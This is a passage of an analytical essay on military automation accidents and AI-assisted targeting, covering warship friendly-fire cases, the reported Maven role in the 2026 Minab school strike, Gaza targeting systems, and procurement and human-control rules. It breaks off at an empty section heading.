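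Investigators put most of the blame on Hodges. They called the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" because he could have known about the weaknesses of the equipment and crew and allowed for them. They added that action at several levels could have prevented the accident. The Navy had relieved Hodges in January 2025. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, wrote that he too had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the group. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025), officials stressed that the accident was preventable despite the constant threat of attack.

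### What the accidents have in common

| | *Vincennes*, 1988 | *John S. McCain*, 2017 | *Gettysburg*, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the equipment showed | A climbing aircraft | Working steering, under another console's control | Unknown tracks, with IFF and data links unreliable |
| What the crew believed | An F-14 was diving at them | The steering had failed | Missiles were coming and all friendly jets had landed |
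| What they did not know about their own equipment | Where the IFF query was listening | Which console had control | That the IFF was failing |
| Who could have corrected them | The air-defence adviser, or the *Sides* | Anyone who took control back at the wheel | The carrier, which knew where its jets were |
| Whom investigators blamed | Nobody in the Navy | The Navy's oversight (NTSB), the ship's officers (Navy) | Mainly the captain |

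In each case the crew misunderstood the state of their own equipment and, as a result, what was happening outside. The officer who readied the Patriot launchers in 2003 made the same kind of mistake about automatic mode. Accurate sensors do not prevent such errors. It would help if a display showed plainly which mode the system is in, who controls it and which parts have failed. For example, Fogarty recommended making the IFF query follow the selected aircraft.

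Correct information was also available nearby in each accident, but it did not reach the person who needed it in a form they acted on. More sensors would have done little to help the crew of the *Vincennes*, which already had the correct altitude on its consoles. The *Gettysburg* did need better equipment, but people aboard the carrier already knew that its jets were still in the air.

### How well the two theories fit

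Normal accident theory fits the *Vincennes* best. A gun battle, a late flight, a parked military aircraft, unusual atmospheric conditions and perhaps a reused track number coincided within seven minutes. Most of these were harmless alone, and hardly anyone could have predicted the combination. Fogarty also judged the ship's training and readiness satisfactory, which is evidence against the ship being simply badly run.

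But high-reliability theory explains part of the accident too. An experienced officer did not check a critical report, and no one acted on the suggestion that the aircraft might be commercial. Inquiries usually have no other unit to compare with, but in this case the *Sides* saw the same aircraft. Its captain correctly judged the aircraft harmless, even though his ship had a less advanced combat system. However, the *Sides* was not in the gunfight and the aircraft was not coming straight at it, so the comparison does not show that its crew was better.

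The *McCain* accident fits high-reliability theory more closely. The crew were tired and unpractised, and the ship routinely ran in a mode that removed a safeguard. These were ordinary weaknesses that a well-run organisation could have found. Perrow's theory does describe how the steering and throttle errors combined in a busy strait, where the crew had little time to sort them out. A simpler control system would have given errors fewer ways to combine.

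Several failures also combined on the *Gettysburg*, but people had known about the main ones for weeks. Perrow's theory predicts few recognisable warnings, so high-reliability theory explains this accident better as well. Navy officials said that similar software faults existed across the fleet and that more than 30 Navy warships had taken part in the sustained fighting. If the other ships had the same faults but did not shoot down friendly aircraft, the *Gettysburg*'s lack of practice with its group may explain why it did. One accident among some 30 ships is too few to show this, because chance could have determined which ship had the first one.

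Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* argues that both theories start after the equipment has entered service. They do little to explain why Aegis lacked the indicator that Jaffe wanted or why the Navy put touch-screen throttles on a destroyer. Ding's account of procurement fills that gap, but the *Gettysburg* accident supports it less well than the others do, because the sailors might have managed with the faulty software if someone had told them about the faults.

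### What the Navy's inquiries leave out

The Navy's inquiries have advantages. Fogarty had the ship's tapes within days, could question the whole crew, and understood the equipment faster than any outsider would have. His report is also more critical of the equipment than *Machine Failing* suggests. He asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens, and Crowe proposed showing whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, which is close to what Jaffe had wanted more than ten years earlier.

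Fogarty did not ask how Aegis had come to lack these features, and, as Ding points out, his report never mentions RCA. Ding thinks military boards avoid the subject because their members do not want to implicate senior procurement officials. That may be so, but Fogarty also had only 25 days, and his task was to establish what had happened on one morning. Either way, the Navy learns what to change on the screen but not why its way of buying equipment produced a poor one.

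Investigations also pay less attention to decisions made above the level of the ship. Crowe acknowledged that the inquiry had not focused on the policy of sending an Aegis cruiser into such confined waters, and then defended the policy. The safety board's report on the *McCain*, by contrast, put the Navy's oversight first. Wikoff's admission in the *Gettysburg* case shows that a service can criticise its own senior commanders, although the public version does not reveal whether any of them faced consequences.

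Much of the record is not public. The Navy blacked out names, penalties and many conclusions in the *Gettysburg* report. After the 2017 collisions, it published a summary but kept its command investigations legally privileged to protect the government in future lawsuits, according to the U.S. Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*. Secrecy that hides who was responsible is harder to justify than wartime secrecy about weapons. Some of the *Gettysburg*'s aircrew were upset by what they saw as a lack of accountability.

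The public summary can also be narrower than the inquiry behind it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the *Gettysburg* accident to a lack of joint training, forceful backup and cohesion. The press release does not mention the IFF or Link 16. When it came out, officials told reporters that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the accident correcting faults in Aegis. Someone who read only the press release would think the crew had failed even though their equipment worked.

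The inquiries also held captains to different standards. Crowe wrote that officers in combat must rely on their teams and cannot check every report, and he cleared Rogers, whose decision killed 290 people. The *Gettysburg*'s investigators held Hodges responsible for relying on a team and equipment that he should have known were weak, although nobody died. The difference is partly reasonable, because Hodges's equipment had been failing for weeks, whereas Rogers faced a sudden coincidence. But a finding of negligence in 1988 would have embarrassed the United States before Iran and the world, and the armed forces' own inquiry could not show that this had not influenced its conclusion.

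## Reports from the wars in Gaza and Iran

Outsiders studying AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran have not had the access of the Navy's investigators, who could replay what a ship had recorded and question its whole crew. The public evidence consists of leaks, journalists' interviews with anonymous officers, a United Nations inquiry and brief official statements. By late October, the Pentagon had not published its investigation of the most important case, an American strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab on 28 February 2026. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that senior officials planned to delay its release until after the midterm elections.

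Bloomberg published the fullest account of the strike in September 2026, citing people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. Other outlets retold it, including IBTimes UK in *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) and Outlook India in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), so many similar stories rely on the same few people. Even confirmations that seem separate can share a source. Human Rights Watch (2026), in *Iran*, called for reform of the American military in response to a New York Times report about a preliminary American finding. Anonymous officials may also prefer an account that blames the software or another office.

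The UN inquiry came from a fact-finding mission that the Human Rights Council created in 2022 to investigate Iran's treatment of protesters. The mission interviewed 73 people for a report that covered both the protests and the American strikes, and it examined satellite images, videos and weapon fragments. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply. The mission therefore has much better evidence about what hit the school than about how the school became a target.

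### What the Maven Smart System does

A planned air strike usually starts with a database entry that records what is at a location. Analysts propose sites from these entries. Planners rank the sites, choose a weapon for each and estimate civilian harm, and a commander approves the list. After the attack, analysts assess the damage and decide whether to propose the site again.

The Maven Smart System, which the American data company Palantir built under a $1.3 billion contract, brings most of this work into one program. According to Air Force Times, it combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals, and it classifies targets, recommends weapons and drafts strike plans. Users can plan an attack by clicking and dragging, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. The system also works with Claude, Anthropic's large language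 model. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest.

Maven is a decision-support system and does not fire weapons. Senior American officials have said the Pentagon relied on it in Iran to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*).

The best-known claim about Maven's efficiency comes from Emelia Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It reported that about 20 people using Maven in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps could match the output of a targeting cell of some 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison is based on the corps' exercises and concerns how much work the cell got through, not whether as many of the targets were correct.

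If 20 people produce as much as 2,000, each target gets a hundredth of the human time. If a cell has to process 1,000 targets in a 12-hour day, 2,000 people can spend 24 person-hours on each target, while 20 people can spend about 14 person-minutes. Much of the time saved was probably clerical, and losing it does no harm. But in some of that time, a person might have looked at a recent photograph and questioned why it showed a playground.

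### How a school became a target

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), less than 100 yards from the remaining base. A wall separating the school from the base appeared sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to satellite analysis by Amnesty International cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). Separate entrances, a playground and sports markings were also visible years before the war. American intelligence databases still listed the site as an IRGC facility.

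According to officials' accounts summarised in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), at least some intelligence analysts had noticed the changes, but nobody entered them in the main database used for targeting. This may be partly because Iran's navy had not been a priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which had concentrated on Iran's missiles and on countries such as China. The failure resembles the one at Dhahran in 1991, when the office that maintained Patriot's software knew about the clock drift but the crews did not.

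Officials might still have noticed the old record before the attack, because the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts prompting users to re-verify old intelligence. Three sources told CNN that officials ignored repeated warnings of this kind for the sake of "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike, as The New Arab reported in *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

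Maven then recommended the site for attack on the first day of the war, according to Bloomberg's sources. They said that some Central Command staff trusted such recommendations too much, and that work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier conflicts now took minutes.

The military also had specialists in preventing civilian harm, who might have asked what the building was now used for, but they did not assess the site. Bloomberg linked their absence to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. A person then approved the target, or a list that contained it. The public does not know who that person was or what they reviewed before approving it.

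The missiles hit between 10.30 and 11.30 in the morning, while the school was in session. *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026), from the human-rights outlet YAC News, reports the mission's findings in detail. Investigators counted seven points of detonation across the school and the neighbouring base. Two missiles hit the school a short time apart. The first exploded on the lower floor. The second hit the floor above and killed many of the children, who had by then gone upstairs. Weapons specialists identified the missile as a Tomahawk, and the United States is the only country in that war that fires Tomahawks.

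The mission concluded that "the building of the school was the intended point of impact". This means the mistake was in choosing the target, and the missile did not stray from a target inside the base. The finding does not show that anyone at Central Command knew the building was a school.

Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) describes the UN report as finding that the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. This fits poorly with the other accounts. If so, somebody had a specific and perhaps recent reason to attack, and the old database entry would explain less of why the site was hit. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes the mission on failures of verification and outdated intelligence and does not mention a commander. Most of the reporting supports outdated data as the explanation. As early as March, two sources had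 told Reuters about old targeting data, according to The Times of Israel's *US may have struck Iranian girls’ school after using outdated data* (2026).

The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It judged that American forces had been reckless because they knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and went ahead without checking enough. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) disputes the legal reasoning, and Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing. The finding of recklessness depends heavily on what people inside the targeting process knew, which the mission could not investigate. If accurate, CNN's report of ignored alerts would support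 the finding.

### The official response and the death toll

The United States opened a formal investigation in March, after a preliminary assessment found it at fault. An official told Michigan Public (2026) that investigators would interview everyone involved, from planners and commanders to those who carried out the strike. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the United States never targets civilians, and Central Command declined to tell The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) whether AI was involved. President Trump at first blamed Iran. In May, Central Command's head, Admiral Brad Cooper, testified that the strike on the school "correlated" with an American attack, the closest the military has come to accepting responsibility. But an official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit.

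Counts of the dead differ, partly because Iran's internet blackout made early figures hard to confirm. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) reports that Iran's judiciary announced at least 110 dead schoolchildren, 66 boys and 54 girls, although those two figures add up to 120. Summaries of the UN report, such as Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026), often round the numbers.

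| Whose figure | Deaths | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian authorities, March | 168 | Amnesty International |
| Press report, 11 March | At least 175 | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| Press report, 12 March | At least 165 | Michigan Public |
| UN and Iranian officials, March | At least 168 | Livingstone |
| Press report, May | Over 170 | Klare |
| Information sent to the UN, July | At least 168, not a final count | EconoTimes |
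| Minab's prosecutor | 156, including 120 schoolchildren | Shalev |
| UN mission, September | 157, including 123 children | EconoTimes, Shalev |
| Accounts of the UN report, September | At least 156 | Opinio Juris, YAC News |
| Accounts of the UN report, September | More than 150, including about 120 children | Reuters, Global Issues |

The mission's figure of 157 is probably the best, because it is among the latest, comes from investigators who were not party to the war, and differs from the local prosecutor's count by no more than one.

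### What part AI played

According to IBTimes UK's headline, the Pentagon blamed an AI system, while Semafor's headline blamed humans. But both articles describe old information that nobody corrected in time.

Central Command's use of Maven to choose targets in this campaign is well established. Reports from several newsrooms support the claim that the record of the site was out of date. Only Bloomberg's anonymous sources support the claims that Maven recommended this site and that staff trusted its recommendations too much. The New York Times reported that investigators examined whether any AI model was to blame, but their conclusion is not public. It is also not known whether any software analysed recent images of the school, or whether Claude had anything to do with this target.

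David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said on 23 October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a human made the final decision. He did not claim to have seen the investigation, but he is very likely right. Pentagon officials say commanders make every decision to strike, and Bloomberg also described Maven as informing a human decision.

Petraeus's view therefore contradicts almost nobody else's, but it leaves open whether the human decision worked as a check. Maven presented a site that the database labelled as military. If the person approving it consulted the same database, the label seemed to confirm the recommendation independently when both relied on the same entry. A single wrong entry could then cause both the software's error and the person's failure to catch it. According to Semafor, reviewers would have had little reason to doubt the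 target unless they compared new satellite photographs with old ones, and it is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison. In September, witnesses made a similar point to Congress about human approval, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

Without Maven, a traditional cell would probably have listed the site too, because the wrong record was older than the campaign. But a large cell working slowly would have had more chances to discover the error. One of the analysts who had noticed the playground might have seen the list, or someone might have acted on the alerts. The case against the software is therefore mostly about speed. But commanders chose how to use the hours it saved, and they could have devoted some of them to checking old entries.

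The reports of excessive confidence may describe automation bias, but they are weaker evidence of it than the laboratory studies, because Bloomberg's sources were judging their colleagues after children had died. An officer who trusts an official database may also be trusting an institution more than a machine, and might have approved the same entry on a printed list.

The case is also weak evidence of how often Maven's recommendations are wrong. The public learned about this record because the missiles killed more than 100 children. If an equally outdated record had led to a strike on an empty warehouse, there would probably have been no inquiry. Nobody outside the military can estimate an error rate without a count of such strikes and of the bad targets that staff rejected.

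The reported sequence fits high-reliability theory better than Perrow's normal accident theory, because analysts had seen the changes and software had flagged old intelligence. This interpretation depends on the leaks being accurate, however, and a full investigation could still reveal an unforeseen interaction.

### Using more AI to check the targets

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military now uses more open-source information in targeting and has tightened the procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before a strike.

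The independence of this check depends mainly on the information the software uses. Public sources and satellite images both showed a school in Minab. Software that compares the official record with such material has a real chance of finding another outdated entry, because a mistake in the record does not affect a recent photograph. If the software relies mostly on the military's own files, it will tend to repeat their mistakes.

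The new check is less independent in other respects. The same contractor is behind both the check and the recommendations, and they run on the same platform, so a fault in how Maven matches locations to records could affect both. The same staff also read the results. A second model can also miss the same things as the first. For example, both might fail to recognise a school in a former barracks.

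More alerts will not help much if people ignore them. CNN reported that the platform had already warned users about old intelligence before the strike, and that the failure lay in what officials did next. If the improved system flags hundreds of entries during a busy night, a commander will be under the same pressure to proceed. A rule that blocks a strike on a flagged site until a named person has looked at a recent image would be harder to ignore, but it would delay strikes on mobile targets.

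Maven also cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. An analyst who finds a mislabelled school can leave it off today's list, but the wrong entry stays in the database for other users and later wars until somebody changes it. That step failed at Minab, where analysts had already seen the school's playground but the information went no further. For this reason, some defence officials and outside experts remain worried about outdated intelligence.

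Central Command could test the changes by planting mislabelled civilian sites in exercises and counting how many the system flags and, more importantly, how many the staff then remove. Restoring the civilian-harm team would add people whose work does not depend on producing targets, an independence that software on the same platform can't provide.

### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel's use of AI to select targets in Gaza became widely known through Yuval Abraham's reporting for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. In *"Lavender"* (April 2024), Abraham reported interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with the systems.

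In their account, Lavender scores people in Gaza by how likely they are to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or to Islamic Jihad. Its mistakes are about who someone is, which aerial photographs cannot establish. The Gospel recommends buildings as targets, so its mistakes are about what a building is used for, as the mistake at Minab was.

The officers said that Lavender had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 people. The army approved wide use of the lists after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90 per cent correct. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male.

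At 20 seconds each, one person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. The check only confirmed the target's sex, so it could catch a woman marked by mistake but would pass a civilian man who shared a militant's name or had a militant's old phone. If the sample was representative, around 3,700 of the 37,000 were wrongly marked, and confirming their sex would have cleared few of them. The figures are for people on the list, and nobody has published how many of them Israel attacked.

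The Israeli military denied the central claims. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. The dispute is partly about wording, since a database that combines sources and ranks suspects does much of what the officers described. But the claim about independent examination contradicts the officers' accounts. Both accounts could still be true of different units or months if a written rule required a full review and tired officers cut it to 20 seconds. That would be practical drift, unless senior commanders approved the shortcut, as Abraham's sources suggested.

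By contrast, Israeli military personnel in the experiment described earlier approved strikes less readily when software had supplied the information. The findings may differ because the participants had no quota to meet, whereas the officers in Gaza described constant pressure to produce more targets.

Later reporting gave more attention to the limits commanders set on civilian deaths. In December 2024 The New York Times reported that an order on 7 October 2023, the day of the Hamas attack, let mid-ranking Israeli officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. Earlier limits had usually been far lower. The Israeli military acknowledged that its rules had changed after the attack and said it followed the law. Abraham's sources had also described a limit of 15 or 20 civilians for a strike on a junior militant, and more than 100 for some senior Hamas commanders.

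A better algorithm would not have changed those limits. Suppose officers approve ten strikes on people whom Lavender has marked, each with a limit of 15 civilian deaths. At the reported error rate, one of the ten targets is probably the wrong person. The rules allow up to 150 other deaths even if every identification is right. Many strikes would have killed fewer people than the limit allowed, but in this example the limit matters much more than the error rate. The civilian deaths in Gaza resulted partly from a decision that people made and wrote down. The software contributed by supplying targets fast enough for commanders to apply the limit thousands of times.

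### American aircraft lost to friendly fire

Friendly fire also brought down three US F-15s in the early weeks of the Iran war, according to *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026). The three do not include another F-15 lost over Iran in April.

Slayton does not say who shot down the three F-15s in Kuwait. Patriot came under suspicion afterwards, while some anonymous sources blamed a Kuwaiti fighter. If a Patriot battery fired, either the Army's efforts since 2003 to stop crews from trusting a wrong label or an ally's training would need another look. If a fighter pilot fired, the accident would more closely resemble the loss of the Black Hawks over Iraq in 1994. The evidence is too weak to count the F-15 losses as failures of an automated weapon.

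In the latest loss, an F-16 went down near the coast of Oman on 4 December 2026 after what Central Command called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". The pilot ejected and survived. Central Command said that Iranian forces had just launched several drones and missiles at commercial ships and American forces in the area. *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026) notes that this statement, issued two days after the loss, was the military's first public explanation.

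On this account, no ground battery or warship brought the F-16 down. But the assessment is preliminary, and a full investigation is under way. It was not clear whether anything hit the F-16 directly, and Central Command has not said what weapon the other aircraft used, whether its crew queried the F-16's transponder, or whether a computer or a person made the wrong identification. As in the *Gettysburg* case, friendly jets were in the air while drones and missiles approached. In that case, the public learned that faulty identification equipment had played a part only through the Navy's later investigation.

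## Procurement, testing and rules for human control

The *Gettysburg*'s identification equipment went through years of contracts, design and testing before its crew relied on it. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Machine Failing* that many accidents with military software begin in those years, when contractors and procurement officials make choices that crews must later work with.

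### Waterfall development

The American armed forces usually buy software through *waterfall development*. The contractor builds it in fixed stages from requirements to fielding, and users test it only near the end, after the designers have made most of the important choices. According to a study of military aviation mishaps cited by Ding, 70 to 90 per cent of safety-relevant decisions are made in the concept stage, though better concepts would not necessarily prevent the same share of accidents. Matt Jaffe, the engineer who wanted Aegis to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, recalled that RCA sent the Navy a document setting out the software requirements, and the Navy met with RCA once, for a few hours, to review it.

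Ding thinks that keeping users out of development until late makes accidents more likely in three ways. First, programmers have to guess what an operator will need in combat, which leads to poor displays and controls. Hawley remembered an early Patriot interface so sensitive that "an insect could land on it" and change the settings. The Army fielded the interface anyway because it had already paid for it. Second, designers miss weaknesses that depend on how units will use the system. Patriot's software office, for example, assumed that nobody would run a battery for days without a restart. Third, some faults remain even after users find them, because reworking the design would by then cost too much. Hawley calls this the "irreversible waterfall". Programme offices answer mainly for schedule and budget, and rarely have the time or money to rework a design.

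These problems are worse for software than for hardware. The maker of an ordinary refrigerator can list most of the ways it might break, such as a puncture that lets gas escape, but a refrigerator that runs on software can also fail because its owner has changed the Wi-Fi.

Waterfall development survives partly because it suits established contractors and senior procurement officials. The contractors know the military's requirements well, have close ties to officials, and could lose business to newer firms if the method changed. Many of the senior officials learned their jobs under it. But some project managers defend it on safety grounds, since strict requirements give everyone a fixed design to check. Ding disagrees in general but accepts that continuous changes may be unwise for systems such as nuclear command and control.

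Tests at the end of the process can also be too easy. Three weeks after the *Vincennes* shot down the airliner, the General Accounting Office reported on Aegis. It found that threats on the test ranges came only from a predictable area, and that aircraft leaving the area alerted crews that a test was about to start. Crews could roughly predict the threat's direction, timing and type. The auditors had finished their interviews in March 1988, before the accident, so hindsight is unlikely to have influenced what they heard.

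### Three theories and four cases

Ding compares his explanation with normal accident theory and high-reliability theory in four cases: the *Vincennes*, the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the *McCain* collision, and an airlift in which the software worked well. He uses *process tracing*, which means following the decisions in each case and checking which theory would have predicted each one. Other writers had already used the three accidents as examples of excessive complexity or poor training, so these cases favoured the rival theories. His sources include declassified documents, interviews with contractors and military officials, and the archive of an online forum on computer risks. All four cases are American, which he attributes to access.

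The strongest evidence he looks for is a known fault that came from the development process but neither made the system more complex nor could have been fixed by more training. Neither rival theory predicts such a fault. He also looks for signs that development created the conditions that cause failures according to the rival theories, for example by producing a system too complex to understand or too poorly documented to teach.

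Aegis's missing altitude indicator is a fairly good example of the first kind. The *McCain*'s poor technical documentation is a good example of the second, since it would have hampered even an excellent crew. Patriot's long-known trouble with identifying friendly aircraft is harder to classify, because high-reliability theory also predicts that a weak organisation will leave a known fault uncorrected.

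A larger problem is that the American military built most of its software by the waterfall method, including software on many ships and batteries that never had a serious accident. Three accidents with waterfall software therefore cannot show that the method raises the risk. The carrier studies had a similar problem because they covered only successes. Ding included the fourth case for comparison because the military had built its software differently.

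### Kessel Run and the Kabul airlift

In August 2021, as the Taliban took over Afghanistan, the United States and its allies flew more than 120,000 people out of Kabul in 17 days. The U.S. Air Force scheduled the flights with a planning tool from Kessel Run, its own software unit, which develops programs in short cycles with frequent user testing. The operation involved 2,627 flights, far more traffic than the designers had allowed for, and the tool began to have trouble loading.

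Within 12 hours the team had made several fixes. Engineers tested their changes on a separate version first, while liaison officers told them what the planners needed. Brian Beachkofski, who led Kessel Run at the time, thinks this would have been impossible with software that users first saw in one large release. The programme that Kessel Run replaced, which Lockheed Martin won in 2006, still had little contact with users ten years after its requirements were set.

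The episode is good evidence that programmers in close contact with users can repair software quickly, but much weaker evidence about accidents. Nobody knows how a waterfall tool would have performed in the same 17 days, and one short success could be luck. Kessel Run's programmers also worked for the Air Force, whereas contractors built the software in the other three cases, so the advantage may have come from having the programmers in-house. The tool did not fire weapons, and the mishap Ding describes is an aircraft that takes off without refuelling support and has to land somewhere that won't accept its passengers. He acknowledges both the short record and the different stakes.

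Repairs within 12 hours could have helped at Dhahran, where corrected software took ten days to reach the battery, but they would not have helped the Patriot crew that had about a minute to judge the Tornado. Quick repairs help only if someone notices a fault early enough to fix it before it kills people, so they depend on the attention to small anomalies that high-reliability theory recommends.

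A better test would follow several weapon systems for years under each development method and compare their accidents and close calls. Ding notes that this may become possible because the Navy is moving Aegis and other major systems to more continuous development.

### What official rules require

The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). Designers must let each weapon's commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The armed services must test each weapon realistically against an enemy who adapts, and must test later changes too. The controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, and operators must be able to see the system's status, a requirement aimed at the kind of mistake that all three warship crews made. The services must also certify that operators have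 had suitable training, and must review that training periodically.

New autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. One exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend a base or a crewed ship or vehicle against sudden or mass attacks, provided they target objects rather than people. A Patriot battery guarding an air base would probably qualify, as would an Aegis cruiser defending itself. The exemption is understandable, because these weapons have long been in service and their crews have little time to react, but it covers the types of weapon involved in several of the worst known accidents. Exempt weapons must still be tested and their operators trained.

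The directive does not cover non-weapon systems, so it probably does not apply to a decision-support system such as Maven. Outsiders also have difficulty learning how the approval process works in practice. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons in connection with the process.

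The White House memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. According to CSIS, the directive had never before had a fixed revision cycle. No new version appears to be public, though the Pentagon may have issued one without releasing it. The memorandum also ordered a training curriculum on AI and standard methods for testing it, both within 120 days. It sets no minimum length for the training and no skill level that operators must reach.

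Other governments use different words for similar aims. The Cove reports that British policy requires "appropriate human oversight", while NATO's principles call for judgment, care and clear human responsibility. In September 2025, 42 states taking part in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons jointly supported "meaningful human control".

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. These states agree that people who use military AI or approve its use should have enough training to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. Drafts from the UN talks have also included operator training and measures against automation bias. However, the declaration is a political pledge, and neither it nor the drafts are legally binding.

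| Rule | What it requires of people or organisations | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Law of war | Lawful attacks, whatever the weapon | States and their forces, as law |
| Directive 3000.09 | Human judgment, realistic tests, certified training | The Pentagon and its forces, until its leaders change it |
| White House memorandum | An AI curriculum and standard test methods | American agencies, though nobody can enforce it in court |
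| British policy | Appropriate human oversight | The Ministry of Defence and its forces |
| NATO principles | Judgment, care and clear responsibility | Member states, as a political commitment |
| Political Declaration | Training against automation bias | Endorsing states, as a pledge |
| UN draft text | Training and measures against automation bias | Nobody, unless states adopt it |

The directive is a binding order for American officers, but a service can easily comply with it by certifying a poor course. Another problem with the pledges is that researchers know little about how to train people out of automation bias. The best evidence that such training can work is still the small process-plant experiment, in which trainees saw the aid make mistakes.

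### "A warm body"

Hawley writes that for roughly 20 years an earlier rule of this kind required Patriot and similar weapons to remain under "positive human control", a term nobody had clearly defined. Officials, developers and users all confidently said they met the requirement, even if that meant little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station". In his experience the rule had little effect on how the Army developed or used the weapons.

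The law he cites was narrower than his account suggests. It required an "affirmative human decision" before strategic defences fired at ballistic missiles early in their flight, whereas Patriot intercepts shorter-range missiles near the end of theirs. Patriot's developers may therefore have had a weaker legal duty than he implies. His observation about how they interpreted the law is still useful because the current American standard is also vague.

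In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to make the rules for human control more precise, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports. If Congress enacts it, the committee's draft of the annual defence bill would require that operators can supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. Operators would have to receive adequate data about what the system was doing, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. The draft would also write the existing review process into law, which would make it harder for a defence secretary to drop.

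The Patriot batteries of 2003 already had many of the features in the draft. Operators watched a display and could halt an engagement, and the crew that shot down the Tornado had completed its training. The Army lacked evidence that crews could recognise a wrong label in the time they had. Neither the features in the draft nor a certificate of training would provide that evidence.

A rule could instead require crews to catch a given share of planted errors, but this would be demanding to test. A crew that caught all of 29 planted errors would only just meet a 90 per cent standard with 95 per cent confidence, because a crew that catches 90 per cent of errors would have about a 5 per cent chance of a perfect score. If errors were as rare as 1 track in 1,000, the crew would have to work through about 29,000 tracks to see 29 of them. Testers would need to make errors much more common than they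 are in service, which would also make the crew more alert than usual, so the result would show how well the crew performs when it expects errors.

The most promising part of the Senate draft may be a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The carrier researchers had no such record. A good record would show how often people catch a new weapon's mistakes, and would reveal recurring faults before they caused an accident. But units would have to report their own mistakes, and Sagan found that nuclear units had reasons to play theirs down.

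### A smaller test office

The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, approves the test plans for major programmes, sets standards for realistic tests and evaluates whether the weapons it oversees have met those standards. Because it does not develop or buy the weapons, it has less to gain than the services from a good result. Its former director, Michael Gilmore, warned that the Army's training standard was no longer adequate for Patriot.

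In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive, about half its previous staff of 94. He wrote in his memo that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. In 2026 the Pentagon proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds in its budget request, according to the Arms Control Association. Congress decides the final amount, and the Senate draft would make the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected in realistic conditions.

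The services carry out most tests themselves, so shrinking the office will not necessarily reduce the number of tests. Cutting any work that merely duplicated theirs would do little harm. But a second evaluation is most useful when it is independent, which here means done by people whose interests differ from the services'. With half the staff, the office will probably have to evaluate fewer weapons or examine each less closely, just as the number of autonomous weapons is growing.

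### Faster fielding

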